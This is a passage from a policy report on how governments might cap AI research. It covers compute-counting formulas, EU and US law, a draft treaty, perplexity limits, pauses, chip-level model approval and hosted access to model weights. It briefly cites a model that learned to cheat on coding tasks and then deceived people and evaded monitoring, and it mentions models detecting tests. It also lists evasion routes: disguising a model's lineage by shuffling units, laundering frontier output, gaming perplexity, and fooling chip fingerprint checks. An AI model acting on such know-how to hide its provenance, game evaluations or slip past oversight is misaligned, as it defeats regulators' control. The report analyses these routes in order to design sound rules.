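At T = 10^22, the cumulative formula restricts all six experiments. The discounted formula restricts only the sixth, as does the rule on own compute. With λ at 10^-3, the discounted formula would restrict all six. It distinguishes between experiments on the reference checkpoint only if λ is between about 7.3 × 10^-4 and 8.3 × 10^-4, where it forbids the reinforcement learning but permits the fine-tuning. Regulators would have to find that range again for every checkpoint, so in practice the choice of λ would mostly determine which checkpoints are banned.

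### What existing laws count

Laws in the EU, California and New York set a precedent for adding up compute across several stages of a model's training. They use the total to decide which developers have duties, such as testing their models and reporting incidents. None of them caps the compute a researcher may use, and the EU's AI Act largely exempts research. In the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, the Act does not apply to models developed solely for scientific research, or to any research, testing or development before a model reaches the market.

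The AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to cumulative training compute. The Commission's non-binding guidelines explain how it expects developers to calculate the total. As a general rule, developers must count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating any training text that is not publicly available. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Anyone who starts from existing weights, or merges several sets of them, must include the compute that produced those weights. The guidelines allow the final estimate to be off by up to 30 per cent.

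Developers may leave out evaluations, auxiliary models such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning, and the training of a teacher model used in distillation. They may also leave out compute that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. The Commission wants to know how capable one model is likely to be, so it counts what went into the weights rather than what the developer learned. A government drafting a research ceiling could borrow the Commission's method for tracing a checkpoint's history, but it would have to drop the exemption for lessons learnt by humans, because that exemption covers the research a ceiling is mainly meant to limit.

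The guidelines use the relative formula for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a ratio because a given modification takes more compute on a model with more parameters, so a fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify large models. A ratio makes sense for assigning duties, which for most such providers cover only the modification, but it makes less sense for a research ceiling, which is meant to be stricter for large models.

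If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. These defaults are usually stricter than a third of the original compute. A company modifying a checkpoint trained with 10^26 FLOP could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP if it knew the original figure, but only a tenth of that if it didn't. This gives companies a reason to ask developers for the figure, though the default doesn't require developers to provide it.

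The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its published answers about the guidelines. All five test experiments on the reference checkpoint use thousands of times less compute than the threshold, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would not have reached it either. Composer 2.5 might be an exception. If Cursor really used more than five times the compute of the original training, it would count as a provider for any version it offered in the EU.

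The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second, unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the second company added only 22 per cent of the original compute, so by the Commission's criterion it is not the provider, and the first company never crossed the threshold. If the first company had done the extra training itself, the Commission would have treated both stages as part of one model's lifecycle and counted their compute together. The Commission could still act in such a case, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

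The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, apparently without changing how the Act counts compute. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes the amendment as a response to practical problems such as missing technical standards. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models would soon exceed the limit.

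California's SB 53 uses a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers it covers must, among other duties, publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the count as cumulative. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer.

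But the definition of a frontier developer is narrower, covering only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. This seems to produce the same gap as in the EU, at ten times the compute. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25, the model's total compute exceeds the threshold, but neither company has used that much. Someone who fine-tunes a frontier checkpoint with 3 × 10^19 FLOP is even further from being a frontier developer, however much compute the checkpoint took to train. Inherited compute therefore counts toward a model's classification under SB 53, but apparently not toward determining who has duties.

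New York followed California with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She objected at the time that the bill placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amended law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that a company's revenue, rather than compute, now decides whether it is a "large frontier developer" with extra duties. The revenue threshold is $500 million a year, so a small group working on a frontier checkpoint would fall below it however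 the compute was counted.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and rescinded by President Trump in January 2025, required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the order did not specify how to treat fine-tuning. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, continued with another 9 × 10^25 labeled as fine-tuning, and argued that neither stage required a report. The AI Act avoids this ambiguity by using the word "cumulative".

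California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed compute threshold for later training. Fine-tuning a model already above 10^26 operations would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That threshold is 30 per cent of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the Commission's third, but only 3 per cent for one trained with 10^27. A fixed threshold avoids the main defect of the relative formula, though this one was still far too high to affect small experiments.

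### Counting fine-tuning above 15 per cent

Pistillo and Villalobos considered a simple cumulative count of compute for the United States but rejected it because it would have included fine-tuning that merely makes a model follow instructions or human preferences. It would also have been hard to enforce, because by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. They instead propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one run or several.

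They derive the figure from the scaling law in the *Chinchilla* paper, a 2022 study of how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. In the form they use, the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. They estimate the random variation in the error at about 1 per cent, so an improvement has to be about 2 per cent before one can be reasonably sure that it is real. The necessary increase in compute is

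0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144,

or 14.4 per cent, which they round up. In their view, fine-tuning beyond this point is disguised retraining. At 10^26 operations, 15 per cent would cost about $15 million, so the rule would not burden individuals or small laboratories.

The derivation shows how much extra pretraining measurably improves a model's ability to predict text. It is of little use for judging fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which can change a model's behaviour using far less compute. R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics, for example, took no more than 2 per cent of the pretraining FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions, citing a method that greatly improved performance on many tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pretraining compute. Their 15 per cent is a threshold for detecting a change in general prediction error, and there is no particular reason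 to expect models to become dangerous at that point.

As an example, they write that models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would come within the American threshold of 10^26. This does not follow from the rule, because such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning to reach the threshold, almost six times its original training. If a developer adds exactly 15 per cent, the original model must have taken about 8.7 × 10^25 operations for the total to reach 10^26.

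The proposal would nevertheless close the gap in the earlier EU example, where a second company added 22 per cent and pushed a model over the threshold. It would barely limit research, because 15 per cent of the reference checkpoint's compute is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for 60,000 runs of test experiment 1.

Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could build a safety buffer into the pretraining threshold by setting it below the amount of compute that worries them. This would allow for later improvements without anyone having to monitor ordinary fine-tuning. Given the five- to twentyfold gain from post-training that they cite, regulators concerned about models with the abilities that 10^25 FLOP of plain pretraining gives would set the threshold between 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

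The buffer lowers the threshold for new models, so it has no effect on the reference checkpoint once that checkpoint is public. By the same estimates, post-training could make the checkpoint equivalent to a model trained with 6 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The buffer must also exceed any improvement people find later, which is hard to guarantee when some companies already use more compute for the later stages of training than for pretraining.

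### Difficult family trees

All three formulas require a figure for inherited compute, and for many models nobody outside the developer has one. This matters less under a cumulative rule with T at 10^22, because an official needs to know only that a checkpoint is above the limit. For an 8-billion-parameter model, even a tenfold error makes no difference. The discounted formula is much more sensitive. If the true figure for the reference checkpoint could be 30 per cent higher or lower than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute left for the experiment at λ = 5 × 10^-4 is anywhere between 2.2 × 10^21 and 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Test experiment 2 fits throughout that range, but two runs of it fit only under the lower estimates of inherited compute.

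Outsiders can usually estimate an open-weight model's compute if they know how much text it was trained on. The Commission's guidelines give the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, which is intended for models that use all their parameters for every token. The reference checkpoint uses only some of its trillion parameters for each token, so counting all of them gives 1.2 × 10^26 instead of 1.2 × 10^25. This mistake alone would make the checkpoint a frontier model under Californian law.

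People often merge models by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one checkpoint. Averaging two versions of the reference checkpoint takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP, which one chip can do in a fraction of a second. The Commission's instruction is to include the compute behind the combined weights, but it does not specify whether to count a shared base more than once. If an official added up the full training compute of 14 fine-tuned copies of the 8-billion-parameter model, the total would exceed 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, although the merged model would still have 8 billion parameters and come from one pretraining run. The sensible approach is to count each training run once, but this requires knowing every run that contributed to the merged model.

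Compute is harder to count for distillation, because the teacher contributes text instead of weights. In test experiment 5, the Commission would count the compute used to pretrain the student, to train it further and, if the text is not public, to generate the text with the teacher. The total is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The teacher's training, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, does not count. If it did, the student would be above the EU threshold.

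Pistillo and Villalobos propose an intermediate solution. When a developer has reused a model in this way, regulators would adjust the compute calculation for savings of up to about ten times. They cite one model distilled from a 7-billion-parameter Llama with 50 times less compute, and experiments in which distilled models used 60 per cent less compute to match others. Multiplying the student's total by ten gives 7.2 × 10^24, still below the threshold. The multiplier is meant to estimate what the student gained, which is more relevant to capability than the teacher's full training compute. But one number can't be accurate for most students when the savings range from 2.5 to 50 times.

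It would also be hard to decide where a strict count of ancestors should stop. Any recent collection of web pages is likely to include AI-written answers, as the one used to train DeepSeek's base model did. If inherited compute includes the compute of every model whose output appears in the training data, test experiment 6, which seems to inherit nothing, could inherit the compute of several frontier models. The Commission avoids this by excluding publicly available AI-written text, since developers may be unable to tell it from other text. The exclusion is practical, but it creates a loophole. A developer could pay for a billion tokens of frontier output, publish the file, and train on it without counting the compute used to generate it.

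The last difficulty is that thousands of projects can use the same pretraining run. If 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP were counted for each of the 80,000 Llama variants on Hugging Face, the total would be 5.8 × 10^28, nearly five thousand times the compute that produced the reference checkpoint. Whether to count the same FLOP repeatedly depends on the purpose. A measure of how capable each model might be should include the full amount every time, because a checkpoint is equally capable whether one person uses it or 80,000 do. If the purpose is to limit total computation, the pretraining run should be counted only once.

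One could divide a checkpoint's pretraining compute among the projects that use it, so that λ is the fraction counted against each project. A λ of 5 × 10^-4 would count one two-thousandth of the pretraining compute against each project, as if 2,000 projects shared the checkpoint. But the fraction would then fall as a checkpoint became more popular, so the most widely copied frontier model would be the easiest to use under the ceiling, and a group that kept its checkpoint private would have the largest fraction counted against it.

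### Proving where a model came from

Any rule on inherited compute gives researchers a reason to misstate their model's history. Under the cumulative and discounted formulas, a researcher gains by claiming a smaller ancestor or none. Under the relative formula, a researcher gains by overstating the inherited compute, because a larger figure permits a larger experiment. Inspectors would need to check for understatement under the first two formulas and overstatement under the relative one.

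An inspector can most easily prove that a model descends from a particular checkpoint by comparing both sets of weights. Pretraining starts from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models do not match position by position. Light fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly. LoRA leaves especially clear evidence because the difference between the modified and original weight matrices is the product of two thin matrices, a pattern that separate training would not produce by chance.

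A researcher who wants to hide a model's connection to the pretrained model it was built from can shuffle the internal units within a layer and adjust the next layer to match. The order of the units is arbitrary, so the model's outputs stay identical, but its weights look different in a direct comparison. An inspector would have to match up the units before comparing the weights. Long further training weakens the resemblance, and for a closed model the comparison requires the developer's cooperation or a secure way to compare the files without revealing them.

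None of this helps with distillation, because the student's weights come from its own starting checkpoint. The teacher leaves traces only in the student's writing style and errors, which are weaker evidence because a model can also pick them up from public web pages. Sales records may be more useful when the teacher runs on its developer's computers, since the developer can see that a customer has bought a billion tokens of worked solutions. No such record exists if the researcher runs an open-weight teacher on their own chips.

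Proving that a model has no frontier ancestor is harder still, since an inspector can't compare it with every checkpoint that might exist. The researcher could instead record the training run by saving the random starting weights, the training data and a copy of the model at regular intervals. An inspector would then repeat the training for some intervals, chosen at random. For test experiment 6, repeating 1 per cent of the run takes 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, or between five and six hours on 16 H100s at 35 per cent of their rated speed. The results may differ slightly from the saved copies, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so the inspector needs a tolerance that a forger can't exploit. The inspector must also check whether a frontier model wrote the training data, which can't yet be done reliably.

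Such records are practical for new models if developers know in advance that they must keep them. For existing models, many of the records were probably never made or are held by companies with no duty to share them. Regulators could put the burden of proof on researchers by treating any checkpoint without a documented history as above the limit. This would stop people from using missing records to evade the rule, but it would also exclude many small, harmless models whose developers had no reason to document them. Officials could investigate each of the best-known checkpoints once and publish the result, so that later users would not have to prove its history themselves.

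## Limiting which models may be used

A cumulative count of compute works in practice as a ban on heavily trained models, so a government could also regulate the choice of model directly. Experiments could use only models below a set size, or on an approved list, whatever the experiment itself costs. The rule restricts an experiment when

m(model) > S,

where m is some measure of the model and S is the limit. Original training compute is one possible measure. Others are the total number of parameters, the number active for each token, and the model's score on tests of capability.

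The formula does not include the experiment's own compute. With S at 10 billion parameters and no other limit, probing the reference checkpoint for 2 × 10^18 FLOP is illegal, but training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 trillion tokens is legal, even though it takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as pretraining the reference checkpoint did. A size limit can therefore supplement a ceiling on own compute or on training runs, but it can't replace either.

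### Four measures and the models they misjudge

Total parameters are the easiest to check, because anyone who has the file can count them. But the count overstates how much compute sparse models use. The reference checkpoint, for example, uses only a tenth of its trillion parameters for each token. A model that used all trillion would take ten times as much compute to train on the same text (1.2 × 10^26 FLOP), but a limit on total parameters would apply equally to both.

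A limit on active parameters would instead be too loose for sparse models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, with 37 billion active parameters, did better on AIME 2024 than the Llama model distilled from R1, even though the Llama model uses all 70 billion of its parameters. A limit of 50 billion active parameters would therefore permit the stronger model and forbid the weaker one. It would also encourage developers to keep adding weights to sparse models, since they could do so without raising the active count.

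Engineers compress models in two main ways, and each affects the measures differently. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 shrinks the reference checkpoint's file from one terabyte to 500 gigabytes but leaves the parameter count unchanged, so a limit on parameters would still exclude the model, but a limit on file size might not. Pruning removes weights that contribute little. If an engineer pruned 40 per cent of the reference checkpoint, all from parts the model rarely uses, the copy would have 600 billion parameters, still activate about 100 billion per token, and might keep most of its ability. It would meet a limit of 700 billion total parameters, which the original exceeds.

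Neither kind of compression changes a model's original training compute, but inspectors must know which model the copy came from to count it. The measure also works fairly well for sparse models, though Gundlach and colleagues estimate that such designs are twice as efficient, which suggests that it understates them somewhat. It works worst for distilled models. The 8-billion-parameter student in test experiment 5 counts as 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the European Commission's method, or 1.3 × 10^25 if the teacher's training is included. The lower figure omits most of the computation behind the teacher's answers, and the higher one puts the student level with a model 125 times its size.

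| Measure | Sparse model (reference checkpoint) | Pruned copy of it | Distilled 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion, too high | 600 billion, probably too low | 8 billion, too low |
| Active parameters | 100 billion, too low | about 100 billion, too low | 8 billion, too low |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly fair | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly too high | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, too low, or 1.3 × 10^25, too high |
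| Measured capability | fair if the tests are good | fair if the tests are good | fair on tested tasks, uncertain elsewhere |

Measured capability is hard to use as a limit, although it seems the best of the four because it doesn't depend on how the model was made. A regulator needs to know the most a model can do, which may be more than it does in a test. Scher points out that nobody can currently establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Evaluators can fine-tune a model to bring out hidden ability, but the test is then itself a low-compute experiment on the model whose legal status is in doubt.

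For models that might automate AI research, Scher sketches a rule under which computer code may make up no more than 5 per cent of the training data and the finished model must score below a threshold on tests of AI research. Inspectors would then have some evidence if the tests missed something. The cap on code would also make the models much less useful for ordinary purposes, since programming is one of the main things people want from language models.

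### A treaty that covers use

The draft treaty on a global compute cap by Andrea Miotti and a co-author (2023, revised 2025) applies its thresholds to AI systems instead of training runs. Under the 2023 text, countries would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any system above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP. A lower Danger Threshold starts at 10^21 FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the two would have to show that they follow safeguards. Suggested safeguards include information security, risk assessments and outside audits.

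The treaty's ban on using models above the Moratorium Threshold covers every experiment. The reference checkpoint's training compute is twelve times that threshold, so the treaty would forbid all five test experiments on it and make it illegal even to keep a copy. MIRI's draft sets its general limit on training at the same 10^24 FLOP but lets people continue using older models above it. It would therefore allow a researcher to probe DeepSeek-R1, while the treaty would forbid it.

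The lower band includes the 8-billion-parameter model, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a student who runs it at home would have to show compliance with safeguards written for companies. Test experiment 6, at 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, also falls in this band. It could go ahead with safeguards, as could nearly all research on better pretraining at that scale. The draft defines "algorithmic improvement" in its first article, but none of its obligations use the term. The treaty would therefore stop small experiments on frontier models while permitting much of the research that a ceiling is mainly meant to prevent.

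Several definitions would need more work. The thresholds depend on the compute "required to develop" a system, which could mean the amount the developer used or the least that anyone would now need. On the second reading, a model might drop out of the ban as methods improve, even if its weights stay the same. The text also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers mostly train at 16 bits or fewer. Its drafters call the thresholds imperfect proxies and provide for a review at least once a year. They also separately ban human-level AI, however much compute it took to develop, and let countries add limits based on parameter count or test scores.

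### The exchange over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so developers should compare how well their models do this. If a model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, its average error, or loss, over N tokens is

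L = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p), and perplexity = e^L.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower values. Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements, even though competitors can see from them where the company stands. He also suggested that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

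An advantage of limiting perplexity instead of training compute is that the limit would not admit stronger models as pretraining methods improve. If somebody finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with half the compute, the model's perplexity stays the same, but a fixed limit in FLOP would now allow a stronger model than before.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's models show how much a limit on loss could miss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A Chinese commentary on the reply, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*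 (极客慢生活, 2026), puts the losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between 0.902 and 0.904. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit set between those losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built all three models on one base, which would explain their near-identical losses. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's graph shows that pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's level might therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released up to late 2025. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period and measured the loss on a small amount of text.

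Developers could also game a limit on perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives probability zero to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this, but a developer might also change how text is divided into tokens or train the model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues doubt that anyone could always tell such changes from honest research. They still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

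Lorica reports two further problems that Anthropic pointed out. Companies could spend the time under a limit looking for better ways to train models, and they would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from 2025 in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring. Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties and suggested combining perplexity with other measurements. The two companies agree on this more than their exchange suggests, though neither has proposed a number.

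A perplexity limit either rules out a fixed checkpoint or allows any amount of experimentation on it, because pretraining determines the base model's perplexity and none of the first five test experiments changes it. Measuring perplexity again after fine-tuning wouldn't help, because training on instructions or problems usually makes a model slightly worse at predicting general text. The model would therefore look weaker after an experiment that had made it more useful.

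Similarly, if officials test only the starting model, an experiment could produce a model that exceeds a limit on measured capability. With a limit of 140, GPT-4o would have qualified with a score of 127, but reinforcement learning then raised its apparent descendant's score to 149. Officials would also have to test the resulting model, which they could do only after the experiment was over.

### How long a fixed limit would hold

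Small models quickly catch up with older large ones, at least on some tasks. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 in January 2025 has 1.5 billion parameters and solved 28.9 per cent of AIME 2024, while GPT-4o solved 9.3 per cent in DeepSeek's own comparison. OpenAI had released GPT-4o eight months earlier, and it is more than a hundred times larger according to an outside estimate. The example is extreme because the small model learned from a reasoning model, whereas GPT-4o does not reason at length before answering. GPT-4o is still the better model for general work.

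Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a broader measurement, covering 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a straight-line formula that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, from its base model's perplexity and its release date. With perplexity held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models with equally good pretraining improved 52 per cent as fast.

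At that rate, a model ten points behind today's leader would reach the leader's current score in about seventeen months without any improvement in pretraining. A limit on parameters would probably lose its effect sooner, because developers could also improve the pretraining of small models. But some of the gain in Ivanov's sample may come from training on the answers of increasingly strong models, and that source of gain would end if a halt froze the frontier. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models, or would hold if a limit pushed all the effort into post-training.

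Regulators could lower S each year to compensate, but that would ban models that people already have and use. It would also leave what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Companies could keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using on large models. If the limit ended, or a company broke it, capabilities could jump close to where they would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to restrict progress in pretraining algorithms too, which brings back the problem that a limit on models was supposed to avoid.

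### Waiting periods and pauses

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. The essay itself, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), presents five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. The legally required wait would start at 60 to 90 days.

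The waiting period restricts what a new model may do as a researcher, but its effect on experiments on the model itself is less clear. The rule seems to cover using the model to write training text for a successor, but not probing it. Fine-tuning the model to improve it is a borderline case. Older models remain available for any research, and the new one for purposes other than capabilities research, such as safety work.

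Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much such waits would delay automation. In the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures assume that companies apply the wait to every improvement in a model, and Lifland stresses that the figures are very uncertain.

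Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to improve alignment and the security of the weights. Other research continued, and Lifland estimates that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. One reader of the passage suspected that Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run and would spend the time on post-training anyway. Either way, a pause in pretraining affects none of the six test experiments, except the sixth if "pretraining" includes small models.

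OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on 18 August 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). By these descriptions, the August pause did not cover pretraining or other kinds of post-training, nor did the September pause cover work on less capable models.

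The September pause is the closest real case to a rule about models. OpenAI stopped evaluation along with training, even though evaluation changes no weights and can take as little compute as probing. The incident arose from what a running model could reach, so the number of operations did not matter. OpenAI ended the pause after eleven days and now runs frontier training with no live internet access, which suggests that some risks call for limits on where a model runs as much as on who may experiment with it.

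### Chips that run only approved models

A company can enforce a pause on its own models by instructing its staff. To enforce a limit on everyone, a government would need some technical check, and Scher's catalogue of mechanisms includes restricting chips to approved models. The chips could run only models on an approved list, any model not on a banned list, or any model below a certain size. Scher's purpose is to keep chips from running models that could carry out restricted research, but the same check would limit experiments on those models.

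In a simple version, a chip loading a model would calculate a short fingerprint of the weights and run the model only if that fingerprint is on a list the regulator has signed. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so a list of forbidden models would be almost useless in this form, since anyone could alter a weight slightly and load the file again. A list of approved models doesn't have this weakness, because the altered copy's fingerprint wouldn't be on it.

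Scher prefers an approved list for a different reason. Nobody can rule out that an untested model has a dangerous ability, so it is safer to forbid models until somebody has examined them. A list can also correct the errors of a size limit by excluding a small distilled model that does unusually well and including a large one that only forecasts the weather. To get a model approved, developers might filter its training data, train it to forget or refuse certain work, or have it evaluated, though Scher warns that all of these methods are still unreliable. The examination would also take time, because each variant of a model has its own fingerprint, and Hugging Face has tens of thousands of Llama variants.

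Fingerprint checks could still allow probing and ablation on an approved model, because both can leave the stored file unchanged. They would block full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because the first update produces a new set of weights that the chip would not run. LoRA leaves the original file unchanged and adds a separate adapter. A chip that checked only the original file would not detect the adapter, so test experiment 1 could go ahead.

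How to prove which model a chip is running is still an unsolved problem. Weights and input data are both numbers that the chip multiplies, so a program could load an approved model but run a different one by feeding in its weights as input data. Each chip holds only part of a large model's weights, so the check has to cover all the parts together. The makers of AI chips and software also keep much of their design secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to trust what a chip reports about itself. Scher names the copy protection on films and software as the nearest precedent, and it has a poor record.

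Inspectors could instead take a sample of a data centre's answers and reproduce them with a trusted copy of the approved model. That would show where those answers came from but not what the chips did the rest of the time. Neither method works on hardware that inspectors haven't found. The pruned copy of the reference checkpoint takes 300 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and fits on four or five H100s, well below the 16 that MIRI's draft would allow outside declared facilities.

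### The six experiments under a size cap

If the rule limited models to 10 billion total parameters, a researcher could replace the reference checkpoint with the 8-billion-parameter model and keep the rest of each design.

| Test experiment | As designed | Own compute with the 8-billion model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tuning | forbidden | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | forbidden | 1.0 × 10^20 |
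| 3. Ablation | forbidden | 8 × 10^18 |
| 4. Probing | forbidden | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| 5. Distillation | forbidden, because of the teacher | 6.4 × 10^19 |
| 6. Pretraining a small model | permitted | 1.1 × 10^22, unchanged |

The cap reverses the result of a ceiling on own compute at 10^22 FLOP, which forbids only the sixth experiment. It also leaves a gap in the fifth experiment. If somebody has already generated the billion tokens, perhaps before the rule took effect, a researcher can train the student on them without running the teacher. The student starts under the cap and stays under it however much it learns.

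Moving to the smaller model cuts the compute of the first four experiments by a factor of 12.5, so the researcher can repeat them more often and try more variations. This helps with questions that small models can answer, but the restriction hurts research whose results depend on scale. Fine-tuning produces a much weaker model, which is the purpose of the rule. An ablation identifies parts that matter in the 8-billion-parameter model, but the larger model may do the same task differently. Misalignment after training on insecure code may not appear at all in the smaller model.

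Reinforcement learning experiments on small models can also produce false negatives. DeepSeek's early attempts failed on small models before the approach worked at 32 billion parameters, so researchers limited to 10 billion parameters might have given it up. A 40-billion-parameter cap would have let them discover that it works, but it would also have allowed the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which scored within about five percentage points of the 671-billion-parameter R1-Zero on AIME 2024.

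## Restricting access to weights

A size limit bars everyone from using a frontier checkpoint for any purpose. A government could instead let people use the checkpoint but restrict who holds a copy of the weights. The holder, usually the developer, would run outside researchers' experiments on its own computers and send back the results. The kind of access the holder offers would then determine what researchers could do.

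### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, as in a chatbot, the user sends a prompt, the host runs the model, and the user receives a text answer, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. This allows only part of one of the five test experiments on the reference checkpoint. In test experiment 5, the teacher can generate its billion tokens this way, but the researcher has to train the student somewhere else.

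A fine-tuning service also accepts training examples. The host updates a copy of the model, or a LoRA adapter, and the customer can query the result without receiving the weights. This is enough for test experiment 1, and for all of test experiment 5 if the service also offers the student model. Test experiment 2 needs a service that can repeatedly generate attempts, accept scores for them and update the model, so uploading examples is not enough.

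A researcher with remote access to a model's internal activity can run test experiments 3 and 4. The researcher names a layer, and the host either returns the numbers that layer produced or replaces them with others. A researcher who has the weights can run all five experiments, and nobody else can watch or interrupt them.

| Access | 1. Fine-tuning | 2. Reinforcement learning | 3. Ablation | 4. Probing | 5. Distillation |
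|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | no | no | no | no | teacher's part |
| Fine-tuning service | yes | if it supports repeated scoring | no | no | yes, if it offers the student |
| Remote reading | no | no | yes | yes | teacher's part |
| Possession | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A host that combined fine-tuning with remote reading could offer all five experiments without releasing the weights. A rule that requires hosted access therefore prohibits none of them, but it lets the host, or a government that instructs the host, refuse or limit them. The rule has no effect on test experiment 6, which doesn't use anyone's weights.

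Remote reading can turn into possession if the host is careless about what leaves the building. Suppose that each of the reference checkpoint's layers, 100 of them, produces 10,000 numbers per token. The recordings for test experiment 4 would then come to

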